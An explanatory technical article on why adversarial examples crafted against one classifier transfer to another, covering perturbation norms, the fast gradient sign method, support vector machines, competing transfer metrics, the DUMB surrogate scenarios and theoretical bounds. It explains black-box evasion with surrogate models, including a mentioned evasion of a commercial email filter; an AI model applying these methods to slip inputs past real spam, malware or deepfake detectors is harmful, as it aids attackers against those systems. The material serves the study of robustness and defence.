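# When adversarial examples transfer between models: formal conditions, shared function classes and black-box attacks on support vector machines

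## What are adversarial examples, black-box attacks and support vector machines?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, a spammer might misspell a few telltale words to get a message past a filter, or an attacker might add a pattern too faint for people to notice to a photograph so that an image classifier names the wrong object. Such changes are easiest to find when the attacker knows the model's inner workings. However, an input crafted against one model often works against a second model whose inner workings the attacker has never seen. This is called transfer, and it allows attackers to target privately held systems such as spam filters and malware detectors.

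The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) dates the first work on attacks against learning systems to 2004, before the deep-learning boom. Researchers noticed transfer about a decade later. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers using a stand-in model trained on separate data. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and found that the same altered images fooled networks with different settings or training data. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that adversarial examples arise because these models behave largely linearly.

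### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns a label. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities; for a PDF file, they might be counts of each keyword. With two classes, the usual labels are +1 and −1, and most classifiers compute a score g(x), then return +1 if the score is zero or more and −1 if it is below zero. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary.

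A loss ℓ measures how badly the score at x fits the correct label y. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss on the training data. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to increase the loss. The input gradient ∇ₓℓ, the vector of the loss's partial derivatives with respect to each number in the input, guides this change. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding feature changes.

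### How big is a perturbation?

Write r for the perturbation, so that the altered input is x + r. "Small" needs a ruler, and three are in common use:

- The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm (or max norm) is the largest change to any single feature.
- The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

For r = (−0.2, 0.2), the ℓ₂, ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ norms are about 0.28, 0.2 and 0.4. The choice of norm affects what kind of changes an attack makes. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* that on images, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ limits usually lead to a slight change in every pixel, while an ℓ₁ limit leads to large changes in a few pixels, which look like salt-and-pepper noise. Other applications have their own constraints. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*,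 Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) measured changes to malicious PDF files by the number of added keywords, which is an ℓ₁ distance. They allowed only additions because removing an object can easily corrupt the file.

The attacker's problem also has two versions. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest ℓ₂ change that produces a chosen wrong label. Biggio and colleagues instead limited the size of the change and pushed the score as far to the wrong side as that limit allowed, because a defender can catch an input just across the boundary by shifting the threshold a little. The second version also makes sense for transfer, since the second model's boundary will rarely lie exactly where the first model's does.

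### The one-step gradient attack

For a small perturbation r, the loss at x + r is roughly the loss at x plus the inner product r·∇ₓℓ. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. The inner product is then largest when every feature moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

r = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ)

Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient computation and no search. With an ℓ₂ budget, the best step points along the gradient, and with an ℓ₁ budget, the attacker uses the whole budget on the feature whose gradient entry is largest in magnitude.

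A two-feature example shows how the attack works. Let the score be g(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ and take the input x = (1, 0.5), whose correct label is +1. The score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the classifier labels it correctly. Under the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·g(x))), the loss is 0.313 and the input gradient is about (−0.81, 1.08), whose signs are minus and plus. With ε = 0.2, the attack changes the input to (0.8, 0.7). The score becomes 2.4 − 2.8 = −0.4, which flips the predicted label to −1 and raises the loss to 0.913.

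The size of the perturbation the attacker needs depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, the score falls by (3 + 4)ε, so any ε above 1/7, about 0.143, is enough. Under ℓ₂, the score falls by 5ε, because the vector (3, −4) has length 5, so ε must exceed 0.2. Under ℓ₁, ε must exceed 0.25, and the attacker changes only the second feature.

A change of 0.2 is large when the features are 1 and 0.5. But the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of features. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so if the weights have average absolute value m, the score can change by 784εm while no pixel changes by more than ε.

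When the score is linear, as it is here, the single step changes it as much as any perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget can. When the score is curved, the step only approximates the strongest perturbation, so attackers usually take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the input back into the permitted region whenever it leaves.

### Full access, query access and no access

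All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which usually requires the model's parameters. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture.

Query access is a weaker form of access, in which the attacker submits inputs and reads the outputs, as any customer of a cloud service can. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient numerically. If the outputs are only labels, the attacker can still use methods that search along the decision boundary. Queries can cost money or attract attention, so much of the research has tried to reduce the number needed. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. An attacker with no access can't test anything on the model before the real attempt.

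Papers define "black-box" differently. For NIST, a black-box attacker on a deployed classifier can send queries but has no prior knowledge of the architecture or training data. Demontis and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who cannot send queries, but who knows how the system turns raw objects into features and ideally has data from the same distribution as the training data. NIST would classify those last two assumptions as "gray-box". In the broad sense, which covers both definitions, a black-box attack is any attack made without the target's parameters or gradients, whether or not it uses queries.

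An attacker who can't compute the gradient of the target, the model they want to fool, can use the gradient of a surrogate, a model they train themselves. They craft the adversarial example on the surrogate, to which they have full access, and then send it to the target. Some papers call the surrogate a "substitute" or "source" model. An attacker who can query the target may label the surrogate's training data with the target's outputs, including its mistakes. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) assumes this kind of access, with the target returning only labels. Without queries, the attacker has to use the true labels. The 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues warns that the surrogate may then be a poor approximation unless the target is very accurate. NIST mentions a case outside the laboratory, in which researchers evaded the email protection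 of the security company Proofpoint with insights from a "shadow" model they had trained.

### Support vector machines

Support vector machines are convenient for studying transfer because there is an explicit formula for what they learn. In the simplest case, the machine is a linear classifier for two classes, f(x) = sign(w·x + b). Its boundary, where w·x + b = 0, is a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The weight vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and b shifts the hyperplane along w. A point x lies at distance |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ from the boundary. The gradient of the score w·x + b is w at every input, so the direction of attack doesn't depend on the starting point.

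If one hyperplane separates the training data, infinitely many do. The hard-margin machine picks the one with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so one can fix the scale by requiring that the nearest points score +1 or −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖₂, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest w:

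minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training point i

Real data often overlap, and then no w satisfies all the constraints. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to such data. Their soft margin gives each point a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, the amount by which it may fall short, and charges for it:

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

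The parameter C sets the penalty for slack. A low C allows some violations in return for a wide margin, while a high C favours classifying every training point correctly. *Support Vector Machines*, from the user guide for the software library scikit-learn, recommends a default of 1 and a lower value for noisy data.

At the solution, each point's slack equals its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ)). Once a point is correctly classified and beyond the margin, its hinge loss and the gradient of that loss are both zero, so an attacker cannot use the gradient to choose a direction. Demontis and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking with the loss −y·g(x), whose gradient for a linear machine is −yw everywhere.

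The formula for w comes from what optimisation theory calls the dual problem. Attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each hard-margin constraint and form

L = ½‖w‖₂² − Σ αᵢ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1)

At the solution the derivatives of L with respect to w and b are both zero. The first condition gives the weight vector and the second ties the multipliers together:

w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0

The learned direction is thus a weighted sum of training points, with one class added, the other subtracted, and the two classes given equal total weight. Points beyond the margin have αᵢ = 0 and don't contribute to the sum. The remaining points are the support vectors. A soft margin adds the constraint αᵢ ≤ C, which limits how much any one point can contribute.

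The two-feature classifier above is the support vector machine obtained by training on two points, (1, 0.5) with label +1 and (0.76, 0.82) with label −1. Both multipliers are 12.5, so w* = 12.5 × (0.24, −0.32) = (3, −4), and b is 0. The margin is 1/5, or 0.2, which is the ℓ₂ distance the attacker had to cover from (1, 0.5). Adding training points does not change the classifier as long as they lie on their correct side with scores beyond ±1. Two machines with quite different training sets can therefore be identical if they have the same support vectors.

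With more than two classes, the one-versus-rest approach trains a separate machine for each class against all the others and picks the label with the highest score. For the ten digits, this gives ten weight vectors. One-versus-one, the main alternative, trains a machine for every pair of classes, or 45 for the digits. To change the label from i to j under one-versus-rest with linear machines, an attacker has to close the gap between the two classes' scores. Moving along wⱼ − wᵢ closes it fastest per unit of ℓ₂ distance.

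Many data sets need a curved boundary. A kernel SVM sends each input through a feature map φ and looks for a hyperplane among the mapped points. Training and scoring use the mapped points only through their inner products, so the SVM can compute a kernel k(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z) without computing φ itself. For example, in two dimensions the kernel (x·z)² corresponds to φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²), and a flat boundary in those three coordinates can be an ellipse in the original two. The popular RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖₂²), corresponds to a space of infinitely many dimensions. The score becomes g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b, and its gradient now generally varies from one input to the next.

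### Function classes and what two models may share

A function class is the set of functions that a learning method can choose from. For linear classifiers on two features, it contains every function of the form sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), and the learning rule determines the values of w₁, w₂ and b. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine share this class, but they usually produce different lines from the same data because logistic regression minimises the logistic loss and the support vector machine favours a wide margin. Using an RBF kernel changes the function class, so the support vector machine can draw a closed curve around a cluster of points, which no linear classifier can do.

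A surrogate and a target may share a function class, training data, a learning rule, features, or any combination of these. Papernot and colleagues divide pairs of models more coarsely, by whether both were trained with the same technique. This division doesn't separate function class from learning rule. For example, it counts a linear support vector machine and a logistic regression as different techniques, although both can represent the same decision boundaries. The table lists the components separately.

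| Surrogate and target | Function class | Training data | Learning rule | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear support vector machines, separate data | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Linear support vector machine and logistic regression | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Linear and RBF support vector machines | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Two linear support vector machines, one on word counts and one on message length and timing | Different | Same | Same | Different |

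Both machines in the last pair are linear, but each in its own features, so as functions of the email itself they belong to different classes. Rewording the email while keeping its length and timing the same changes the first machine's score but not the second's.

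## What does it mean for an adversarial example to transfer?

To measure how often adversarial examples transfer from a surrogate to a target, researchers have to decide whether to count inputs that the target misclassified before the attack and inputs on which the attack failed against the surrogate. They have made these choices differently, so the same experiment can yield quite different transfer rates.

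### Four definitions

In this section, f(x) is the surrogate's label for x, f′(x) is the target's label, y is the correct label, and x* is the input that the attacker crafts from x using the surrogate.

Papernot and colleagues count the inputs in a set X whose label under the target changes:

Ω = number of x in X with f′(x) ≠ f′(x*)

This formula does not include the correct label, so an attack that accidentally turns a wrong label into a right one adds to the count. The formula also does not require the attack to have worked on the surrogate. In their experiments, Papernot and colleagues report a slightly different measure, the percentage of crafted inputs that the target misclassifies.

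Demontis and colleagues define transferability as the target's loss at the crafted input:

T = ℓ(y, x*), computed with the target's parameters

This measure gives a number for each input instead of a yes or no, so it also shows when an attack almost works. Suppose the surrogate is the two-feature classifier with score 3x₁ − 4x₂, and the target's score is 3x₁ − 3x₂. The one-step attack with ε = 0.2 moved the input (1, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.7), lowering the surrogate's score from 1 to −0.4. The target's score falls from 1.5 to 0.3, so the target still gives the correct label, +1. Under the loss −y·(score), T rises from −1.5 to −0.3, and the label would flip once T passed zero.

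Because the loss varies smoothly, Demontis and colleagues can use calculus to work out how much of an attack transfers. But the loss also depends on the target's scale. Multiplying the target's weights by 10 changes no labels but makes T ten times as large, so T is better for comparing attacks on one target than for comparing targets.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, define transfer as an event. It occurs at x if both models are right before the attack and both are wrong after it:

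f(x) = f′(x) = y, f(x*) ≠ y and f′(x*) ≠ y

The probability of this event over random inputs is the joint rate, for which they prove upper and lower bounds.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, use the same conditions as a filter. They discard every input that either model got wrong at the start and every attack that failed on the surrogate. The transfer rate is the share of the remaining crafted inputs that fool the target:

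Pr( f′(x*) ≠ y, given that f(x) = f′(x) = y and f(x*) ≠ y )

All of this concerns untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model assigns any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label yₜ, and Yang and colleagues then require f(x*) = f′(x*) = yₜ. The distinction matters only when there are more than two classes, as in digit recognition. If an attacker alters a 3 so that the surrogate classifies it as an 8, as intended, but the target classifies it as a 5, the attack has transferred only in the untargeted sense. That is enough for someone who wants to avoid being identified by a face-recognition system, but not for someone who wants to pass as a specific colleague.

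### One experiment, five numbers

Suppose a researcher tests an attack on 100 inputs. Both models classify 90 of them correctly, and the target misclassifies the other 10. The attack fools the surrogate on 75 of the 90, and 45 of those 75 crafted inputs also fool the target. Of the 15 that fail on the surrogate, 3 fool the target. The attack changes no labels on the 10 inputs that the target already misclassified.

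The table also includes a measure from *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026), which divides the number of new errors the target makes by the number of inputs it originally got right, whether or not the examples fooled the surrogate.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label changes (Papernot and colleagues) | 45 + 3 | 48 |
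| Joint rate (Yang and colleagues) | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Filtered rate (Tramèr and colleagues) | 45 / 75 | 60% |
| Success on inputs the target first got right (Mamede and colleagues) | 48 / 90 | 53% |
| Target's error under attack (Demontis and colleagues, in their digit experiments) | (45 + 3 + 10) / 100 | 58% |

T depends on the target's scores, so the counts alone do not determine it. But if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average T is the target's error rate, 58%.

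The joint rate is the product of three rates: how often both models are right, how often the attack then fools the surrogate, and how often an attack that fools the surrogate also fools the target. Here that is 90/100 × 75/90 × 45/75 = 45%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues for a conditional probability because a joint probability varies with the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack, which makes it hard to compare transfer between settings.

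The filtered rate has the opposite weakness, since it can make a weak attack look strong. If an attack fools the surrogate on only 5 of the 100 inputs and 4 of those also fool the target, the filtered rate is 80% and the joint rate is 4%. An attacker would probably care most about the 53%, because malware that the detector already misses needs no attack, and the attacker doesn't care whether the surrogate was fooled too.

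The target's plain error is the easiest figure to misread because it includes mistakes the attack did not cause. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, report the accuracy of image classifiers on crafted images without filtering. Some of their targets had undergone adversarial training, a defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data. Against attacks from ordinary surrogates, these targets averaged 48% accuracy, or 52% error. Most such models in the study classify only about 57–69% of unaltered images correctly, so well over half of that 52% error would probably occur without any attack.

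### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Adversarial examples transfer between these models" can mean at least three things:

- The crafted point transfers: f′(x*) ≠ y for the particular x* that the attack found on the surrogate.
- A common adversarial point exists: some perturbation r within the budget gives both f(x + r) ≠ y and f′(x + r) ≠ y.
- One direction works against a whole function class: there is a vector d such that moving x far enough along d changes the label given by every accurate classifier in the class.

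If a point crafted against one model fools both, then a common adversarial point exists, but the reverse doesn't hold. Tramèr and colleagues imagine two models trained on separate subsets of the features, like the email classifiers that used word counts and message timing. An attack crafted on one model leaves the other's score unchanged, but an attacker who changed both sets of features could still fool both models if the budget allowed it. Tramèr and colleagues also built a set of digit images on which attacks didn't transfer between two models that both saw every pixel, even though common adversarial points existed.

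The claim about a direction covers many models but doesn't limit how far the input must move in that direction. The distance can differ between classifiers, and for some it may be so large that anyone would notice the change. If the distance stays within the budget for every classifier in the class, an attacker who knows the direction doesn't need a surrogate.

An attacker with one attempt needs the crafted point to transfer. Knowing that some point fools both models is little help if finding it requires looking inside the target. Knowing whether such a point exists is more useful to a defender, because if there is none within the budget, no adversarial example crafted on the surrogate for that input can transfer to the target within that budget.

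Experiments can blur this distinction too. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors of deepfakes (faces that AI has generated or altered) and attacked each one with images crafted on the others. Averaged over surrogates, the success rate was 7.21% for one attack and 19.52% for another. They then counted an image as a success if *any* version of it, from either attack and any eligible surrogate, fooled the target. This raised the rate to 64.48%, even though they excluded surrogates that shared the target's network design or had been trained on all the manipulated images used to train the target. To achieve the higher rate, an attacker would have to know which version of each image to send, or try them until one worked, so Mamede and colleagues call it an upper bound.

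### Budget and confidence

A transfer rate means little without the perturbation budget, which varies widely between studies. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images, used ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 of the pixel range, which is nearly imperceptible, to 32/255, which is clearly visible. Mamede and colleagues used 8/255, and Awad and colleagues used 16/255. Papernot and colleagues used 0.3, or about 77/255, for some of their attacks on handwritten digits, but a digit stays legible under changes that would spoil a photograph.

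Tramèr and colleagues measured how large a budget is needed for transfer. They moved digit images in a direction that fools a surrogate neural network and recorded where each model's label changed. On average, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away in ℓ₂ distance, and the gap between its boundary and the target's was 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the target had undergone adversarial training. Even then, the two distances add up to 2.27, well within the attack's budget of 5. With a budget of 1.7, the same pair of models would presumably have looked much safer.

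Transfer also depends on whether the attacker seeks the smallest change that works (a minimum-distance attack) or uses the whole budget (a maximum-confidence attack). In the two-feature example, the surrogate's label flips when ε passes 0.143. At that point the target's score is still 0.64, so the minimum-distance attack does not transfer. With a budget of 0.3, the maximum-confidence attack lowers the surrogate's score to −1.1 and the target's to −0.3, which flips both labels. Demontis and colleagues use maximum-confidence attacks for this reason, although these attacks change the input more.

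Papernot and colleagues mix the two. Their formal definition describes a minimum-distance attack, but many of their experiments use the one-step gradient attack with a fixed ε.

An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor guide to how well it transfers. Mamede and colleagues compared two attacks with the same budget that fooled the surrogates 99.78% and 99.96% of the time, yet one transferred at well over twice the rate of the other. The more transferable attack aimed for a margin beyond the surrogate's boundary. Its examples also had to survive small random rotations, shifts and noise, so the difference can't all be attributed to the margin.

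### What the attacker knows: the DUMB scenarios

In many experiments, the attacker has an unrealistically good surrogate, trained on the same dataset as the target or built with the same architecture. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, encountered this problem when they tried to attack commercial systems and did not know what data to train a surrogate on. Their DUMB framework sorts attacks by whether the surrogate and target match in dataset source, model architecture and class balance (the proportion of training examples in each class).

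| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different |

To test the cases, Alecci and colleagues collected images from Bing and Google for three tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. For each task, they trained three network architectures on each source's images at four levels of class balance, from 50/50 to 20/80, which gave 24 models. Each combination of settings had only one model, so in C1 the surrogate and the target are the same network, which makes the attack white-box.

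Architecture mattered most. The attacks generally did better in the four cases where the architectures matched, and most of them nearly failed in the other four. The main exception was an attack designed for transfer.

When one class, such as cats, made up only 20% of the target's training images, it was easy to make the target classify a cat as a dog and very hard to do the reverse. An average over both classes doesn't show this difference.

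Alecci and colleagues also tried changes that use no surrogate, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. On the hardest task, telling men from women, these changes beat the gradient-based and other optimised attacks in 101 of 336 comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed. Some apparent transfer may therefore just be the effect of damaging the image, which is a good reason to include a surrogate-free control.

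In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) later applied the scenarios to targets with adversarial training. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) applied the four cases with matching class balance to deepfake detectors. A standard multi-step gradient attack on these detectors had success rates of 99.6% in C1, 89.8% in C3, 65.1% in C5 and 66.7% in C7.

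The last two figures don't measure quite what one would expect from the DUMB table, because Serrano and colleagues trained all the surrogates and targets on the same data set. In C5 and C7, only the test images came from elsewhere. The detectors were also worse at classifying those images before any attack. Since the success rate is the share of attacked images that a detector misclassifies, some of the 65.1% and 66.7% may be ordinary error.

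The choice of surrogates and targets can also change a reported rate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) criticises benchmarks that craft attacks only on undefended surrogates. When the attacker could choose a defended surrogate instead, the expected loss of accuracy grew by a factor of 3.73 on the image dataset CIFAR10 and 2.15 on ImageNet, another standard image dataset.

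An average can overstate transfer if it includes models that the attacker had full access to. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) lists an average success rate of 66.8% for an attack crafted on four surrogate networks at once. That average covers 13 targets, including the four surrogates, where the success rates are above 99%. The average for the other nine is about 52%.

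## How much of an attack on one model reaches another?

An attacker who crafts an adversarial example on a surrogate model moves the input in a direction chosen to fool the surrogate. If the surrogate and the target are both linear classifiers, a short formula gives exactly how far the same move carries the input toward the target's decision boundary. For nonlinear models, there are useful approximations, as well as bounds that are much weaker than they look.

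### Two linear classifiers

Let w be the surrogate's weight vector and w′ the target's, and take an input x that the target correctly labels +1. The strongest ℓ₂ attack of length ε on the surrogate moves x by −ε·w/‖w‖₂. This lowers the target's score by ε(w·w′)/‖w‖₂, which equals ε‖w′‖₂R, where R is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. The score starts at d‖w′‖₂, where d is the distance from x to the target's boundary. The factor ‖w′‖₂ cancels, so the attack fools the target if and only if

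εR > d

For an input at distance d = 1, the step must be longer than 2 if the cosine is 0.5 and longer than 10 if it is 0.1. If the cosine is zero or negative, no step of any length in this direction works. The same expression, distance divided by cosine, appears in a proof by Tramèr and colleagues about moving inputs along the difference between the two classes' averages.

A cosine of 0.1 is well above chance in high dimensions. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√n, or 0.036 for the 784 pixels of a digit image. An attacker who picked a direction at random would typically need a step 28 times the distance to the boundary, and half the time would be moving away from it.

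In the earlier example, the surrogate had weights (3, −4), the target had weights (3, −3), and the input was (1, 0.5). The cosine between the weight vectors is 0.99 and the target's boundary is 0.354 away, so the step must exceed 0.357 to flip the target's label, compared with 0.2 for the surrogate's. Almost all of the difference comes from the target's boundary being further away. Misalignment lengthens the required step by only about 1%.

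The formula also explains why minimum-distance attacks transfer badly. If the two boundaries are equally far from the original input, the perturbed input stays on the correct side of the target's boundary whenever the cosine is below 1.

Under other norms, a different quantity replaces the cosine. The one-step gradient attack uses only the signs of the surrogate's weights. It lowers the target's score by ε(A − D), where A is the sum of the target's absolute weights on features where the two models' signs agree, and D is the sum where they disagree. A surrogate whose weights all have the right signs therefore produces as strong an attack as the target itself, even if the magnitudes are wrong. In the example both signs agree, so the one-step attack loses nothing in transfer.

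### Gradient size, alignment and variance

Most models are not linear, but their gradients may barely change over a short step. Demontis and colleagues therefore apply the linear approximation behind the one-step attack to the target's loss. They expect the approximation to work for small perturbations, and for larger ones if the model is linear or strongly regularised.

Write ∇ℓ for the surrogate's input gradient and ∇ℓ′ for the target's. With an ℓ₂ budget, the attacker's step is ε∇ℓ/‖∇ℓ‖₂, and its inner product with ∇ℓ′ gives

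increase in the target's loss ≈ ε(∇ℓ·∇ℓ′)/‖∇ℓ‖₂ = εSR

Here S = ‖∇ℓ′‖₂ is the size of the target's gradient, and R is now the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target would have R = 1 and a gain of εS, so R is the fraction of this white-box gain that the transferred attack achieves. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels because the attacker uses only that gradient's direction.

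For a linear support vector machine attacked with the loss −y·g(x), S is the length of the weight vector, so stronger regularisation, which widens the margin, shrinks S. Demontis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a neural network that distinguished 8s from 9s. As they increased regularisation, its gradients shrank and it made fewer errors under attack.

Their third quantity, the variance V, measures how much the surrogate's loss at a given input varies when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh samples from the same distribution. It does not appear in the formula. The attacker searches for a point where the surrogate's loss is high, but if the loss surface changes a lot between training sets, that point may be specific to one training set, and the target's loss may not be high there. V measures this only indirectly, because if only the offset b of a linear machine varied between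 training sets, V would rise but the direction of attack would stay the same.

Gradient size and variance are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. A linear support vector machine with larger gradients than a neural network isn't necessarily easier to fool, because the two losses may be on different scales. Alignment doesn't depend on scale, so an attacker can use it to rank surrogates of any kind against one target. The experiments discussed later test how well the three quantities predict transfer between support vector machines.

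Alignment at the original input describes only the first step of an attack. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) examines ten-step attacks that randomly resize the image during the attack. Resizing helps some attacks transfer and hurts others. The agreement between gradient signs at the unaltered image did not significantly predict the images for which resizing changed the outcome in any of eight pairs of networks. Measurements taken at every step were better predictors. In one pair, when images were ranked by target margin summed along the attack's path, the probability that resizing hurt the attack was 4% for the lowest fifth and 34% for the highest.

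### What curvature changes

A loss is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance t never changes the gradient by more than βt. A linear loss has β = 0. For a β-smooth loss, the error of the linear approximation is at most βε²/2, so the surrogate's step raises the target's loss by at least

εSR − βε²/2

and by at most εSR + βε²/2.

Suppose S = 2 and β = 1. With an alignment of 0.5, the guaranteed increase is ε − ε²/2, which peaks at 0.5 when ε is 1. With an alignment of 0.1, it peaks at 0.02 when ε is 0.2. In general the peak is S²R²/(2β), so cutting the alignment R to a fifth cuts the peak to a twenty-fifth. In the linear case an attacker could make up for poor alignment with a longer step. Here a longer step may still work, but beyond a certain length the guarantee shrinks and then disappears.

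The upper limit matters to a defender because the target's loss can still rise by βε²/2 even if the two gradients are perpendicular. For example, let the surrogate's score be x₁ and the target's x₁ + 0.01·sin(10,000x₂). The scores never differ by more than 0.01, so any attack that pushes the surrogate's score more than 0.01 past zero fools both models. Yet the sine term makes the target's gradient nearly perpendicular to the surrogate's at most points, with alignment below 0.1 at more than 90% of them. It also raises β to a million. Yang and colleagues also argue in *TRS* that perpendicular gradients do not rule out transfer unless the models are smooth.

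### A lower bound on the probability of transfer

Yang and colleagues turn this reasoning into bounds on the joint rate, the probability that both models are right about a random input and both wrong after the attack. They assume that both losses are β-smooth, that each model predicts the label with the lowest loss, and that the perturbation has ℓ₂ length at most ε. For untargeted attacks the lower bound is

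Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η + η′) − [ε(1 + α) − c(1 − α)]/(ε − c′) − [ε(1 − α)/(ε − c′)]·√(2 − 2R_min)

The symbols are:

- 1 − α is the minimum probability that the attack fools the surrogate.
- η and η′ are the error rates of the surrogate and the target on unaltered inputs.
- R_min is the lowest gradient alignment at any input, with any label.
- c is the smallest value, over the data, of (m − ℓ(x, y) − βε²/2)/‖∇ℓ‖₂, where m is the surrogate's lowest loss for any wrong label at the crafted input.
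- c′ is the largest value of the same fraction for the target, with βε²/2 added instead of subtracted.

The last two are easier to understand as distances. To fool the surrogate, a perturbation must move the input at least c in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, whatever the input. Moving any input more than c′ in the direction of the target's gradient is enough to fool the target. The formula also requires c′ to be less than ε, a condition the theorem does not state. The bound for targeted attacks has the same form, but uses the loss for the attacker's chosen label instead of the correct one.

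The proof starts from the fact that a perturbation that fools the surrogate moves the input at least c along the surrogate's gradient. Two unit vectors with cosine R are √(2 − 2R) apart, so the same perturbation moves the input at least c − ε√(2 − 2R_min) along the target's gradient. Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity rarely exceeds a large multiple of its mean, then limits how often this movement falls short of c′. Finally, the proof subtracts the probability that each model misclassifies the original input and the probability that the attack fails on each model.

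A lower bound of zero or less is vacuous, since every probability meets it. Rearranging the formula shows that it can be positive only if

c − c′ > ε√(2 − 2R_min)

This condition is strict because it requires the target to be easier to fool at its hardest input than the surrogate is at its easiest. If the surrogate and the target are the same model, every successful attack transfers, but c cannot exceed c′, so the bound is never above zero.

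The condition also requires the gradients to be well aligned at every input. If the attack ever works, c is below ε, and c′ is at least 0 unless the target can be fooled at every input without any movement up its gradient. The difference c − c′ is then less than ε, so R_min must exceed 0.5. A single input with poorly aligned gradients therefore makes the bound vacuous.

Yang and colleagues read the bound more favourably, arguing that c′ is small and so the bound has the form C − k√(1 − R_min) with C and k both positive. But if c is small as well, C is about −2α − η − η′, which is not positive. The bound does rise with alignment, as they say, but it gives no information about the actual rate while it remains negative.

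The guarantee is weak partly because it allows for any perturbation that fools the surrogate. If the alignment is 0.5, a step straight along the surrogate's gradient moves half its length along the target's gradient. The distance argument guarantees only that the step doesn't move backwards.

When c − c′ is at least ε√(2 − 2R_min), the proof no longer needs Markov's inequality. Every perturbation that fools the surrogate then also fools the target, and the probability of transfer is at least 1 − α − η − η′. Few pairs of models are likely to meet this condition.

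### An upper bound on the probability of transfer

The upper bound needs one more assumption, that no input gradient of either model is longer than B. It is

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ + ξ′)/[ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + R_max)/2)) − βε²]

where ξ and ξ′ are the two models' average losses on unaltered inputs, R_max is the highest alignment at any input, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives to any wrong label on the data. The denominator must be positive.

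The proof uses the fact that one perturbation can't point fully along two different gradients. For at least one of the models, the perturbation moves no more than ε√((1 + R_max)/2) along the gradient. This limits how much the attack can raise that model's loss for the correct label, and the attack can lower the loss for a wrong label by only about εB. To be fooled, the model must therefore have had a fairly high loss on the original input. Markov's inequality shows that such inputs are rare if the average loss is low.

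Suppose every wrong label has a loss of at least 3, both average losses are 0.1, B and β are 1, and ε is 0.5. If R_max is 1, at most 11.4% of attacks transfer. If R_max is 0, the limit is 10.5%. Alignment has little effect because it only changes a factor that lies between 1 and 2. The limit is low in this example mainly because the models have low loss on ordinary inputs, and the bound implies that the attack would rarely succeed even if the attacker had the target model itself. If ε is 1.5 and R_max is 1, the denominator is negative and the bound no longer applies.

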